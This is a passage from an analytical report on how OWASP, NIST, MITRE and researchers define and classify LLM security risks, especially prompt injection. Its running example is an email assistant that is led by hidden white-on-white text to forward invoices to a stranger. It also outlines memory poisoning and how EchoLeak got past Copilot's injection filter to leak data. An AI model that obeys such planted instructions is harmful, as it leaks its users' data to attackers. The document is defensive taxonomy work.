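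The audit by Iyer and colleagues shows how much a definition can matter. All four work at Palo Alto Networks, one of the OWASP project's sponsors. They used an LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract every attack from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. They excluded attacks on a model's training and sorted the rest into categories. Jailbreaking had 2,869 mentions in 712 papers, and prompt injection had 472 in 192.

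On these figures, researchers mention jailbreaking about six times as often as prompt injection. But Iyer and colleagues count only injections through outside data as prompt injection. If they had also counted jailbreaking, as OWASP does, the same papers would contain 3,341 mentions of prompt injection, about seven times their count. Prompt injection makes up either 13% or 91% of the 3,658 mentions across the five attack categories, depending on the definition.

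The paper counts can't be added the same way, because some papers discuss both. The two counts, 712 and 192, add up to 904, but only 863 of the 932 papers mentioned any attack within the audit's scope, so at least 41 papers appear in both counts.

The LLM's classification errors are too minor to explain a difference like that, which depends far more on the definition used. When people checked 200 of the classifications, they found 16 errors, and only two of these put an attack in the wrong broad category.

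These mentions come from research papers, so they show what researchers write about, not how often products are attacked. We can't use them to judge whether prompt injection deserves first place on the OWASP list. They do raise the question of which definition the classifiers used for OWASP's own incident data, in which prompt injection fell outside the top ten. If they used OWASP's broad definition, which includes jailbreaks, the low count is more surprising. If they used a narrower one, the voters and the classifiers may have been judging different things under the same name.

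Individual techniques have the same problem on a smaller scale. GCG, an automated method for finding text that defeats a model's safety training, appeared under 29 different names in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another such method, had 11 names in 259 papers. Iyer and colleagues merged 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks. Counting names would make the field look far more varied than it is.

### What the 2026 papers propose instead

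Three papers from 2026 try to describe prompt injections in more detail instead of arguing about the name. McHugh divides an attack into seven components. For the stranger's email, an analyst might fill them in like this:

| Component | In the stranger's email |
|---|---|
| Carrier (the harmless-looking content) | A message about a late delivery |
| Delivery vector | Indirect, by email |
| Concealment | White type on a white background |
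| Context-break (what makes the model read the text as a new order) | The wording that introduces the instruction |
| Privilege escalation | Misuse of permissions the assistant already has |
| Payload | Forward the last ten invoices |
| Return channel (how the results reach the attacker) | An email to the stranger |

In the privilege component, McHugh records whether an attack bypassed the model's safety training, misused permissions the agent already had, or did both. This component is the most useful one for the argument about definitions because two analysts who disagree about whether jailbreaking is prompt injection could still fill it in the same way.

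Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, use nine dimensions with two options each. They record, for example, whether the source was trusted, whether the user could see the instruction, and whether the attack was meant to change the agent's memory. They also include the user's task, because the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate request. When a document says to send the finished report to a certain address, an assistant should do so if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user asked for a summary.

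Each dimension affects which defences work. Suppose the email assistant has a long-term memory and the developer stops untrusted mail from triggering any sensitive action. A stranger's message could still add a rule to that memory, and the assistant might treat the rule as trusted guidance in a later session. The developer therefore needs a separate control on what enters the memory, and a general claim of "resistance to prompt injection" would obscure that need.

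Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks only by how the attacker's text gets the model to comply, not by how the text arrived or what the attacker wanted. Their six classes cover changes to the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easy it is to read on inspection, the reason given for complying, the imagined situation and the form of the answer. They collected 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets and labelled several thousand, most of which combined several techniques.

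These schemes also conflict with each other. If the stranger's instruction appeared in white type in one email and black in another, Damianakis and Psounis would put both in the same class, because the model receives identical text. Chang and colleagues would label the white version hidden and the black one visible, and McHugh would record concealment only for the white one. Each choice is sensible for its purpose. The colour may make no difference to the model, but it affects whether a person who checks the email before approving a reply sees the instruction.

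None of the three papers shows that a working group would agree more often by using its scheme. McHugh cites a study in which a detailed taxonomy raised GPT-5's success rate at detecting jailbreaks from 65.9% to 78.0%, but he admits that this doesn't validate his own seven components. Iyer and colleagues did measure agreement on their scheme, which sorts attacks by target and technique. Two people chose the same combination for 86% of 115 attacks. That is a decent result, but they were working from published research, and a volunteer with a two-line incident report would have less information.

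OWASP could hardly put nine dimensions into an awareness list. With two options each, they allow 512 combinations, which doesn't help a developer decide what to worry about first. But the project could use Chang and colleagues' test for adding a dimension, which is that a distinction must capture something the other dimensions don't and must change which defences work.

By that test, jailbreaking should be separate from prompt injection, because limiting an assistant's permissions helps against the stranger's email but does almost nothing to stop the assistant from producing forbidden content. OWASP seems right to include accidents, since the same limits protect the customer whether an instruction came from an attacker or from a badly worded job advertisement. Direct and indirect injection should stay separate, because a customer has rights over her own assistant that a stranger lacks.

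For incident data, the project could record who wrote the instruction, whose rules it broke, and whether the harm came from what the model wrote or from something it did. Iyer and colleagues already use the last distinction to separate attacks on a model's safety training from attacks on its tools. With these three facts about each incident, anyone could count prompt injections under the broad definition, the narrow one or Willison's, so the project wouldn't have to choose one. But public reports may not include these facts, and someone would have to ask the vendor or the researcher for them.

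## How categories are drawn, split and renamed

OWASP's volunteers have moved the boundaries between risks in each edition of their list. For example, some programming assistants recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, publish malicious packages under those names and wait for developers to install them. OWASP filed this attack under overreliance in 2023, because the developer trusted the assistant too much. In 2025 OWASP listed it as an example of misinformation, because the assistant had given a false answer. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's guide to the latest edition, describes it under supply chain risks, because the developer has installed somebody else's malicious code.

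All three headings are reasonable because they describe different parts of the same event. A category can name a weakness (the model invents plausible package names), an attack (someone registers an invented name), a consequence (malicious code runs on the company's computers) or a missing control (nobody compares new packages with an approved list). If a list mixes these kinds of category, one event will fit in several places.

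### What the 2026 entries name

The 2026 list mixes all four. Going by the names and definitions of the entries, they divide roughly like this:

| What the entry names | Entries in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An attack | Prompt injection; data and model poisoning |
| A weakness | Excessive agency; vector and embedding weaknesses |
| A consequence | Sensitive information disclosure; misinformation; hidden context exposure |
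| A missing control | Unbounded consumption; improper output handling |
| None of these | Supply chain risks |

Supply chain risks don't fit because the name only indicates their source. Some other placements are debatable. OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes accidents, so calling it an attack is a little too narrow. Excessive agency could go under missing controls, because one of its three causes is that nobody has to approve irreversible actions.

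There is a good argument for this mixture, even though it looks untidy. In each case, the volunteers chose the name that covers the most material with the least repetition. Prompt injection is one mechanism that leads to many kinds of harm, so a heading for each harm would repeat the same explanation. Misinformation is one harm with several causes, since invented facts, biased data and ambiguous prompts can all produce the same false answer. Unbounded consumption covers several attacks and several kinds of harm that all result from the same missing limit.

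The overlap between categories doesn't harm developers, who only read the same advice under two headings, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who counts incidents or assigns each entry to a different team.

### System prompt leakage

In 2024 volunteers proposed two entries about the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. C27 was about leaks of the prompt, and C06 was about using a leaked prompt to get around its instructions. In OWASP's July newsletter, Krishna Sankar suggested covering both in existing entries. System instructions would be added to the information that developers should protect from disclosure. The prompt injection entry would cover attacks that exploit a leak, and the output handling entry would cover filtering the instructions out of replies.

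The topic got its own entry in 2025, but the text supports much of Sankar's case. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that disclosure of the prompt "does not present the real risk", which lies in problems such as stored secrets and weak access checks. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its system prompt. A customer who reads that figure can exceed it only if the bank relies on the model to enforce it. That reliance is a problem even if nobody sees the prompt, and the solution is to check the limit in ordinary code.

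The separate entry was still useful, because under Sankar's plan a developer who had put a password in the prompt would have had to piece together the advice from three places. But the name suggested the wrong remedy, hiding the prompt better. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends removing system-level data from replies, among other measures, in its guidance on the 2025 list. That helps a little, but OWASP warned that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and watching how it responds.

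In 2026 the entry became Hidden Context Exposure. It now covers everything in the context window that the user isn't meant to see, including retrieved policy documents and tool descriptions. The old name didn't cover these, though they can be just as useful to an attacker. If the email assistant reveals which fields its sending tool accepts, a stranger can write a more precise hidden instruction. Invicti reports that OWASP treats exposure as an amplifier of other risks, with severity ranging from informational to critical.

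The wider scope also created more overlap. HackerDNA lists retrieved passages among the things that can leak under sensitive information disclosure, so an internal policy that the assistant retrieves and reveals now fits both that entry and the one on hidden context. One could file a leak under disclosure if the text is damaging in itself and under hidden context if it mainly helps with the next attack, but a leaked password would still fit both.

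### From overreliance to misinformation

OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM09*, focused on overreliance, in which people or systems trust output that sounds authoritative but is wrong, without checking it. The 2025 entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, is mainly about false output that appears credible, and it describes overreliance only as "a related issue".

Most of the advice stayed the same when the category's name changed. Both versions recommend fine-tuning the model, checking answers against trusted sources, validating output automatically, warning users, designing the interface carefully and following secure coding practices. The 2025 version adds retrieval from verified sources and training for users, and drops a suggestion to split complex tasks among several agents.

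The new name refers to something developers can measure, since counting a model's wrong answers is easier than finding out how much customers trust them. It also fits products where no person reads the output. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 definition covers information credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action.

On the other hand, "overreliance" named a problem that a company can work on even if the model never improves. A company that had built staff training around the term would find that subject reduced to a paragraph. "Misinformation" also makes many people think of false news, so a manager may assume the entry is about elections.

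Whether this is a security matter depends on whether security requires an attacker. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) defines AI security as protecting systems from malicious actions that threaten their confidentiality, integrity or availability. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu all work for Japan's AI Safety Institute and the government agency that hosts it. By their definition, an honest mistake is not a security problem. CoSAI took a similar view when it excluded misinformation from its scope, and OWASP's voters ranked misinformation near the bottom in 2026.

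OWASP disagrees. It cites Air Canada, which a customer successfully sued after its chatbot gave wrong information. It also cites an inaccurate medical chatbot and states that no attacker is needed in that case. The security vendor Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, goes further and claims the incident record shows that the most expensive failures had no attacker. The published figures can't support that claim, because they count incidents without giving their cost.

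These examples don't all belong together. Invented package names are a security matter because attackers exploit them. The Air Canada case looks more like ordinary product liability, and a security team has no special knowledge of an airline's fares. Cases where a wrong answer triggers an action are harder to classify. Suppose the email assistant mistakes an address for a client's and sends a contract there. Nobody attacked it, but confidential data has left the company, and security teams already know how to build the best defences, which are limited permissions and a confirmation step. An entry restricted to invented packages and wrong actions would probably have met less resistance, but it would have left out the Air Canada lawsuit, which gets managers' attention.

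### From denial of service to unbounded consumption

Denial of service is an old term for making a system unavailable, usually by flooding it with requests. The 2023 list had Model Denial of Service at number four and Model Theft at number ten, but the 2025 list uses neither name. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that the guidance on denial of service grew into Unbounded Consumption, which also covers "denial of wallet", an attack that runs up the victim's computing bill. The new entry also includes the part of model theft in which an attacker sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers to make a rough copy.

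OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* justifies the merger by arguing that all these attacks depend on an application that permits excessive and uncontrolled use. This is convincing for floods of requests and unexpected bills, because a limit on each customer's use reduces both, but less so for copying the model, since a patient attacker could stay under the limit for months and pay for that use. Some of the entry's 15 mitigations address only copying, such as hiding the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens or watermarking its output.

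Some of the old model theft entry doesn't fit naturally in the new one. The 2023 entry covered unauthorised access to models and their removal, including copying a model's files from a server, which can be done without sending the model any requests. OWASP kept some advice on restricting access to model storage, but few people would think to look for it under "consumption". A company with "model theft" in its risk register no longer had a matching heading in the OWASP list.

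The entry fits its new name better in the 2026 edition. According to Invicti, it now concentrates on requests that cost an attacker almost nothing and the company a great deal. A limit on requests isn't enough when one request can set off many operations, so OWASP recommends spending caps, token limits, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when its consumption becomes abnormal. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can. The old name, "denial of service", doesn't describe that case well because the company runs up the bill itself.

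### What happens to the old numbers

OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so a new order gives most of them new numbers. LLM01 has meant prompt injection in all three editions. Each number from LLM03 to LLM08 has meant three different things:

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
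| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |

A problem that a company labels "LLM06" could be leaked data, an assistant with too many permissions or a large bill. A chart of LLM06 problems from 2023 to 2026 would mix these different problems unless somebody first relabelled the old records.

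OWASP now adds the year to each entry's number, as in LLM06:2026, which prevents confusion between editions when people include it. In April 2026, insidejob (2026), a site with advice on securing agents, still listed excessive agency as LLM08, its 2023 number, about 17 months after OWASP had changed it. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* correctly reports that improper output handling fell to tenth place, but its table lists the entry as LLM06 and uses its 2023 name. The Cloud Security Alliance numbered its guidance correctly for the 2025 edition, but a reader who looks up its advice on LLM06 using the 2026 list will expect help with computing bills and find help with permissions.

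The project's own records have the same weakness. In April 2024 a volunteer asked OWASP to cover an attack in which poisoned documents in a retrieval system cause a denial of service. The request had the label "llm-04", without a year. At the time that label meant denial of service, the consequence of the attack. In the 2025 edition it meant poisoning, which by coincidence also fits the attack, and now it means supply chain risks.

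OWASP could avoid most of this by giving each risk a permanent identifier and publishing its rank separately. MITRE already works this way in ATLAS, where jailbreaking is AML.T0054 however common or dangerous it is. OWASP would still have to decide when an entry has changed so much that it needs a new identifier. Hidden context exposure could probably keep the identifier for system prompt leakage, because it includes everything the old entry did. Unbounded consumption would be harder to decide, because it combines one old entry with part of another.

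### The model as a component and as an actor

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes that this first edition is dated 2026, so there are now two OWASP lists for 2026, published eight months apart.

The 2026 LLM list draws a boundary between itself and the agentic list. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application, and the agentic list covers a model that has become an actor, with tools, memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to trigger further events. A model that summarises a customer's mail is clearly a component, while an assistant that remembers her preferences, answers her clients and books her meetings is clearly an actor.

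Many products fall between the two. The email assistant can send mail but may forget everything when the customer closes the window, and it isn't obvious whether tools alone make it an actor. A10 Networks, which sells network security products, draws the line at authority, meaning the credentials and permissions an attacker could take over. By that test, the assistant is an actor as soon as it can send a message. CyberSaint separates systems that generate content from systems that take autonomous action. If OWASP applied that distinction strictly, it would have to remove excessive agency from the LLM list, because a model that only writes text can hardly have too much power to act. OWASP kept the entry and added cross-references to the agentic list, both in that entry and in the one on unbounded consumption.

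Sources also disagree about what a team should do once a model counts as an actor. Mend.io takes the boundary to mean that the team should move to the agentic list, while Cyber Security News reports that OWASP wants teams to use both lists. Using both makes more sense, because an agent can still leak data and text it reads, such as a stranger's email, can still trick it. The boundary is best treated as a test of when a team needs to add the agentic list.

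The split lets the volunteers cover problems that the LLM list has no space for. A10 Networks gives poisoned memory and malicious goals that persist over time as examples. But the split also creates a second set of ten entries with its own numbers and publication dates, and developers have to understand the boundary between the lists before they know what to read. Mend.io suggests three questions that developers can answer about each AI component without deciding what an actor is: whether it can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can change.

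### When nobody attacked the agent

Suppose a customer asks an email assistant to clear out old messages, and it deletes a signed contract. No attacker or malicious text is involved. The loss could be classed as excessive agency, because the assistant was able to delete mail, or as misinformation, if the assistant wrongly concluded that the contract had expired. It could also belong on the list of agentic risks, because the assistant took an action.

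Excessive agency seems the best category. Its definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine, covers damaging actions that follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs", and only "manipulated" implies an attacker. Its three causes also help to identify the remedy. If the assistant didn't need to delete mail, the developer should remove that function. If it needed to delete only newsletters, its permissions were too broad. If its whole purpose was to clear out the inbox, it had too much autonomy, and the developer should have it ask before deleting anything permanently or move the messages to a folder where the customer can recover them.

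Misinformation is a poorer fit than excessive agency because the developer can't prevent every wrong conclusion. It may still be worth adding as a second label, since a team that records only excessive agency won't learn how often the model misidentifies messages. The agentic list may well have more detailed advice, but a team should be able to record that the assistant deleted a contract without first settling whether the assistant is an actor.

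### Overlaps in NIST's taxonomy

NIST, a government agency with paid staff, has had similar trouble with its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The taxonomy first separates systems that make predictions from those that generate content, then divides attacks by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable or violating privacy. Kiribuchi and colleagues found that this puts some attacks in several places. Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has three identifiers (NISTAML.011, 026 and 051). They also argue that indirect prompt injection (015) and misaligned outputs (027) describe the same attacks with different objectives.

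Their own scheme sorts attacks by technical method and has eleven main types. It has one class for model poisoning and one for prompt injection, which corresponds to six of NIST's classes. They designed it to avoid overlaps, but some remain possible. For example, it has a separate class for prompt stealing but puts NIST's "prompt extraction" under prompt injection, so a reader with a leaked system prompt might reasonably look in either class.

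Kiribuchi and colleagues are right that the repetition makes NIST's taxonomy harder to use, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Model poisoning should be listed both for readers who want to know what could put a service out of action and for those worried about tampered models from a supplier. But NIST gives it three separate numbers instead of one, so two analysts could record the same incident under different numbers, and anyone adding up the totals might take them for different attacks.

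### OWASP's glossary

Clear definitions would prevent some of these problems. In November 2023, a user called rossja, probably Jason Ross of the core team, requested definitions in issue 244 on OWASP's tracker. The issue was still open six months later, when volunteers were already proposing entries for the next edition. Shared definitions might have helped them notice sooner that two proposed entries described the same risk.

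The project now has a glossary, OWASP's *Glossary of Terms*, which defines each term in a sentence or two. Few people would dispute its definition of AI red teaming as "adversarially probing AI systems to find failures before attackers do". Its definition of an adversarial attack is narrower and requires a deliberate attempt to manipulate a model with inputs designed to cause a specific wrong output. Read literally, this excludes an attacker who floods the email assistant with requests and doesn't care what it answers. Kiribuchi and colleagues count such attacks on a system's resources as adversarial in their survey.

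OWASP's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident is the most useful one for the dispute about attackers. It includes any event in which an AI system is compromised or manipulated, or "causes unintended harm with security consequences". The deleted contract can therefore be an incident even though nobody attacked the assistant. It is unclear whether Air Canada's wrong answer qualifies, because the glossary entry doesn't explain which consequences count as security consequences.

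## Matching one organisation's terms to another's

A glossary settles terms only for the people who use it, and a company rarely gets to choose which one its customers and auditors use. The developers of the email assistant may work from the OWASP list while a customer asks about NIST's framework and an auditor uses the Cloud Security Alliance's controls. These bodies have not agreed on one vocabulary, so volunteers and agencies publish crosswalks, tables that match the entries of one framework to those of another. NIST (2025), for example, has a crosswalk between its profile for generative AI and AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore. A company that has done the AI Verify tests can use the crosswalk to find the related parts of the NIST profile.

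### What a row has to express

Two names side by side are not enough, because the reader also needs to know how they are related. Most mappings need four relations:

| Relation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Both terms cover the same cases | Membership inference in the survey by Kiribuchi and colleagues and in NIST's taxonomy |
| Broader | The first term covers everything in the second, and more | OWASP's prompt injection and NIST's indirect prompt injection |
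| Narrower | The second term covers everything in the first, and more | NIST's indirect prompt injection and OWASP's prompt injection |
| Related | The terms are connected, but neither contains the other | Prompt injection and excessive agency |

(Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.)

Suppose a company has filed 100 incidents under OWASP's prompt injection entry, and in 30 of them the instruction arrived in outside material. If a table just lists "prompt injection" next to NIST's "indirect prompt injection", someone converting the records to NIST's terms will report 100 indirect injections instead of 30. If the row also marked OWASP's term as "broader", they would know to check each incident again. Converting from NIST's term to OWASP's doesn't require this check, because every indirect injection is also a prompt injection in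 OWASP's sense.

Published tables that match terms often don't state how the terms are related. Kiribuchi and colleagues match three of their own attacks to one NIST identifier, Reconstruction, without stating how each is related to it. Anyone going from NIST's "Data Extraction" back to their scheme has to choose between data extraction and prompt stealing. NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, has the same problem. It matches one requirement, to keep an inventory of AI systems, to five ISO items on resources, including data, tools and staff. A company could address one of those five items by documenting its staff and still have no inventory of its AI systems.

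The four relations also assume that both terms name the same kind of thing. A risk can't be broader than a control, for instance. A control reduces a risk, perhaps only partly, so a row that pairs them has to express the relation in some other way. OWASP offers one table that maps in both directions between its list of agentic risks and the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. That helps because readers may want to know what to do about a risk or which risks a requirement deals with, and the answers need not mirror each other.

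### How people make and check one

Some of the clearest instructions for making a mapping come from health care, where hospitals have long had to translate between medical vocabularies. At Health-RI, a Dutch health-data organisation, a mapper reads both definitions in context, picks the relation between the terms and writes down the reasons for any choice that isn't obvious. Someone else then reviews the row. SNOMED International's *General quality assurance principles for maps* adds a record of who made and reviewed each map, and a check that the intended version of each vocabulary was used. It also adds a check for rows where different terms are marked as equivalent to the same target. If two such rows were both right, their terms would be equivalent to each other, so normally at least one row is wrong.

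People skip reading the definitions when they match terms. In *Cross-Framework Mapping*, The Art of Service, which sells crosswalks, describes an error it found in its own data. Controls that restrict access, from eight frameworks, had been matched to a criterion in the German cloud standard C5 called "Access to cloud customer data". That criterion only requires the provider to notify customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data.

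Language models can draft rows quickly and are probably prone to the same mistake. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* includes experimental help of this kind for its collection of AI risks, which keeps mappings in a shared file format called SSSOM, and strongly recommends careful review. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests comparing the machine's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Its measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

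κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts agree on 80% of rows and would agree on 43% by chance, kappa is 0.37 / 0.57, or about 0.65. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* argues that where experts reach only 0.65, nobody should demand 0.90 from a machine. That seems right, but its view that a sample of 20 to 30 controls is sufficient seems optimistic. With 25 rows and these figures, the usual 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.37 to 0.92, so it would be hard to tell a mediocre mapper from an excellent one.

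### Nine frameworks in one appendix

In October 2023 a volunteer opened issue 224 on OWASP's tracker, asking the project to map each of the ten risks to CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. The issue was marked as a topic for the second version and was still open the following May. The 2025 edition put links to other frameworks in each entry. In 2026, as Invicti reports, OWASP replaced these with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to fixed versions of nine frameworks:

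| Framework | What it mainly contains |
|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Techniques for attacking computer systems in general |
| MITRE CWE | Weaknesses in software and hardware |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Outcomes an organisation should achieve |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI and suggested actions |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Control objectives |
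| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks of agents |
| OWASP GenAI Data Security | Data risks and mitigations |
| OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System | A method for scoring severity |

Three of the nine are OWASP's own, though SC Media calls them all external. The nine don't include NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, although it is the NIST document closest in subject to the OWASP list. An analyst who has filed an incident under an AI 100-2 identifier will need another table to find the matching OWASP entry.

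Naming a fixed version of each framework matters because a reference can become wrong when the document it points to is revised. "LLM06" has meant three different risks in three editions, and the CSA matrix gained four controls between versions. NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 names the final draft of that standard, so readers can tell that they need to compare the rows with the published text. If the table named no version, a renumbered clause would look like the mapper's mistake. The appendix still starts to go out of date as soon as one of the nine frameworks changes, but readers can see that it has, and the volunteers can revise one appendix more easily than ten entries.

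The appendix is for someone who starts from the LLM list. The project has a larger, separate resource for compliance teams, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which came out on 1 September, four weeks after the list. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU's AI Act, neither of which is in the appendix. A company can use it to find controls for a risk or look for gaps in what it already does.

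Volunteers have 1,275 combinations of a vulnerability and a framework to keep correct, even before anyone chooses individual controls. If a mapper and a reviewer each spent ten minutes on every combination, one full pass would take 425 hours between them. Some of the 25 frameworks will change every year. A wrong row can be worse than a missing one, because a company may conclude that it has covered a risk when it has not. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a page of tables submitted by users of its framework, warns that a listing is not an endorsement and doesn't imply that either of the documents compared fully covers the other.

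### EchoLeak under five schemes

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an outsider could extract confidential data from a victim's Copilot session without the victim clicking on anything. As with the stranger's email, the attacker's instructions arrived in material that the model read. They got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and a step that removes links, and a Microsoft service that Copilot was allowed to contact then passed the data on. Aim Labs, which had reported the flaw to Microsoft, published its findings on 11 June 2025. Analyses at the time found no sign that criminals had used the flaw.

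The flaw has an entry in CVE, a catalogue that gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number. Microsoft can assign these numbers itself, and the record in GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, shows that it assigned this one. The placements marked below as interpretations follow from the published definitions and are not official.

| Scheme | Placement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | Official |
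| CWE | CWE-74, injection (formerly CWE-77, command injection) | Official |
| CWE | CWE-1427, the specific weakness for LLM prompts | Interpretation |
| OWASP list, 2026 | LLM01, prompt injection, with LLM02 for the disclosure and LLM10 for the way out | Interpretation |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | Interpretation |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection | Interpretation |

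LLM10, improper output handling, belongs in the table because, according to Invicti, the 2026 edition of the entry now covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output. These fetches can carry data to an attacker. A company that read only the first entry would miss this part of the defence.

The CVE record's title describes the flaw as an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and its description uses the term "Ai command injection". Neither contains the phrase "prompt injection". A search for that phrase in CVE titles and descriptions would miss one of the best-known prompt injections, and a classifier that relied heavily on the title would file it under disclosure. OWASP's classifiers may well have handled this record correctly, but it shows how prompt injection could have a low incident count for reasons unrelated to good defences.

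The official CWE label for EchoLeak is also odd, because it became more general even though a more specific one was available. CWE arranges weaknesses in a hierarchy, with general injection (CWE-74) above command injection (CWE-77), and GCVE's *CWE-1427* places the weakness for LLM prompts below command injection. CWE-1427 had existed for almost seven months when Microsoft published the EchoLeak record, but Microsoft used CWE-77. The change log in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the label changed on 20 February 2026, and the record now has only CWE-74.

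CWE-74 is accurate in that prompt injection is a kind of injection, but it puts EchoLeak in the same family as SQL injection, the comparison that the NCSC's David C warned developers about. The record for a flaw in Word's version of Copilot from October 2025 (GCVE has a copy) also carried CWE-77, so Microsoft may simply use the older labels out of habit.

Copies of a record can also fall out of date. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists CWE-77 in a version last modified on 4 August 2025, six months before the label changed. Two analysts with official-looking sources will record different weaknesses if one relies on a copy like that and the other checks the current record.

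### How a new weakness gets into records and tools

CWE had no entry for LLM prompts when the volunteer opened issue 224. MITRE fills such gaps with the help of an AI working group set up by members of the CWE and CVE communities. MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)* invites people to join the group by email. According to Robust Intelligence (2024), an AI security company, people submit suspected gaps and the group discusses whether each one is a weakness within CWE's scope. If it is, the members write it up in CWE's standard format and CWE publishes it as an entry. In July 2024 this process produced CWE-1426, which covers products that fail to check a generative model's output. MITRE (2024) announced one more AI-related weakness on 19 November, and CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) gives the same date for CWE-1427.

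The group has added very little, apparently on purpose. MITRE separates weaknesses specific to AI from ordinary software weaknesses that also occur in AI products, and Inventive HQ's *CWE-1446* counts only four in the specific category. If a chatbot's server has a weak access check, the existing entry for weak access checks covers it. OWASP's volunteers took a similar view in 2023, when they dropped several familiar web problems from their draft.

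A published entry comes into wider use when the people who write vulnerability records choose it. A February 2025 record for GitLab, a software development platform, has the label CWE-1427 for a flaw that let attackers read private issues through prompt injection (GCVE). Amazon used the same label in 2026 (GCVE). A record for Eclipse Theia, a tool for building programming environments, has two labels, CWE-1427 for the injected instructions and CWE-829 for trusting code from an untrusted source (GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*). Databases copy the labels, so scanners and dashboards that read those databases can group flaws by label.

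*Common Weakness Enumeration*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), lists 29 vulnerabilities that cite CWE-1427. EchoLeak can't be among them because its record cites only CWE-74. The count includes only flaws that people have labelled CWE-1427, so the true number of such flaws must be higher.

A weakness can also have a label without being linked to any defence. MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, includes CWE-1427 and gives "prompt injection" as a synonym, but MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists no related defensive techniques. A program that follows links from a vulnerability to its weakness and then to a countermeasure would find nothing at the last step. OWASP's entry, LLM01, has plenty of advice, so a reliable mapping between it and CWE-1427 would be useful in practice.

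### Getting terms into formal standards

Volunteers can also try to get their wording into a standard while a committee is still drafting it. A volunteer can join the committee as an expert for a national standards body. An outside organisation can instead become a liaison, which lets it read drafts, comment and propose text, though only the national bodies can vote. A committee can also cite a volunteer document without copying its text into the standard.

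The OWASP AI Exchange is the most ambitious case. It reports contributing 120 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and the security standard for the EU's AI Act, but the adoption of this material in a finished standard is unconfirmed. A committee may keep a contribution, rewrite it or drop most of it, and standards don't normally credit passages to the people who wrote them. The latest accounts describe both standards as drafts, and the approval that van der Veer reported in early 2025 came from a working group, which is an early stage.

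Once the standards are published, anyone with a copy can easily compare them with the Exchange's text, which is public and whose earlier versions remain on GitHub. The Exchange's text is in the public domain, so a committee can use it without credit. The GenAI project's licence requires credit, which would be awkward in an ISO document.

OWASP's groups use the word "security" differently, so it matters whose definition a standard adopts. The Exchange's *AI Security Overview* defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. This leaves out much of what OWASP's LLM list calls misinformation, because a chatbot can give a wrong answer without any of these happening. If the European standard adopted the Exchange's definition, that definition could carry legal weight that the LLM list will never have, and OWASP would have helped to standardise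 a narrower idea of security than the one in the list, its best-known document.

### One vocabulary or several

The main argument for a single vocabulary is that it would save labour. Giving each pair of ten frameworks its own table of matching terms takes 45 tables, and each table needs checking whenever either framework changes. A shared vocabulary would make these tables unnecessary. It would also make incident counts comparable, and buyers would know which definition applied when a vendor promised "prompt injection protection".

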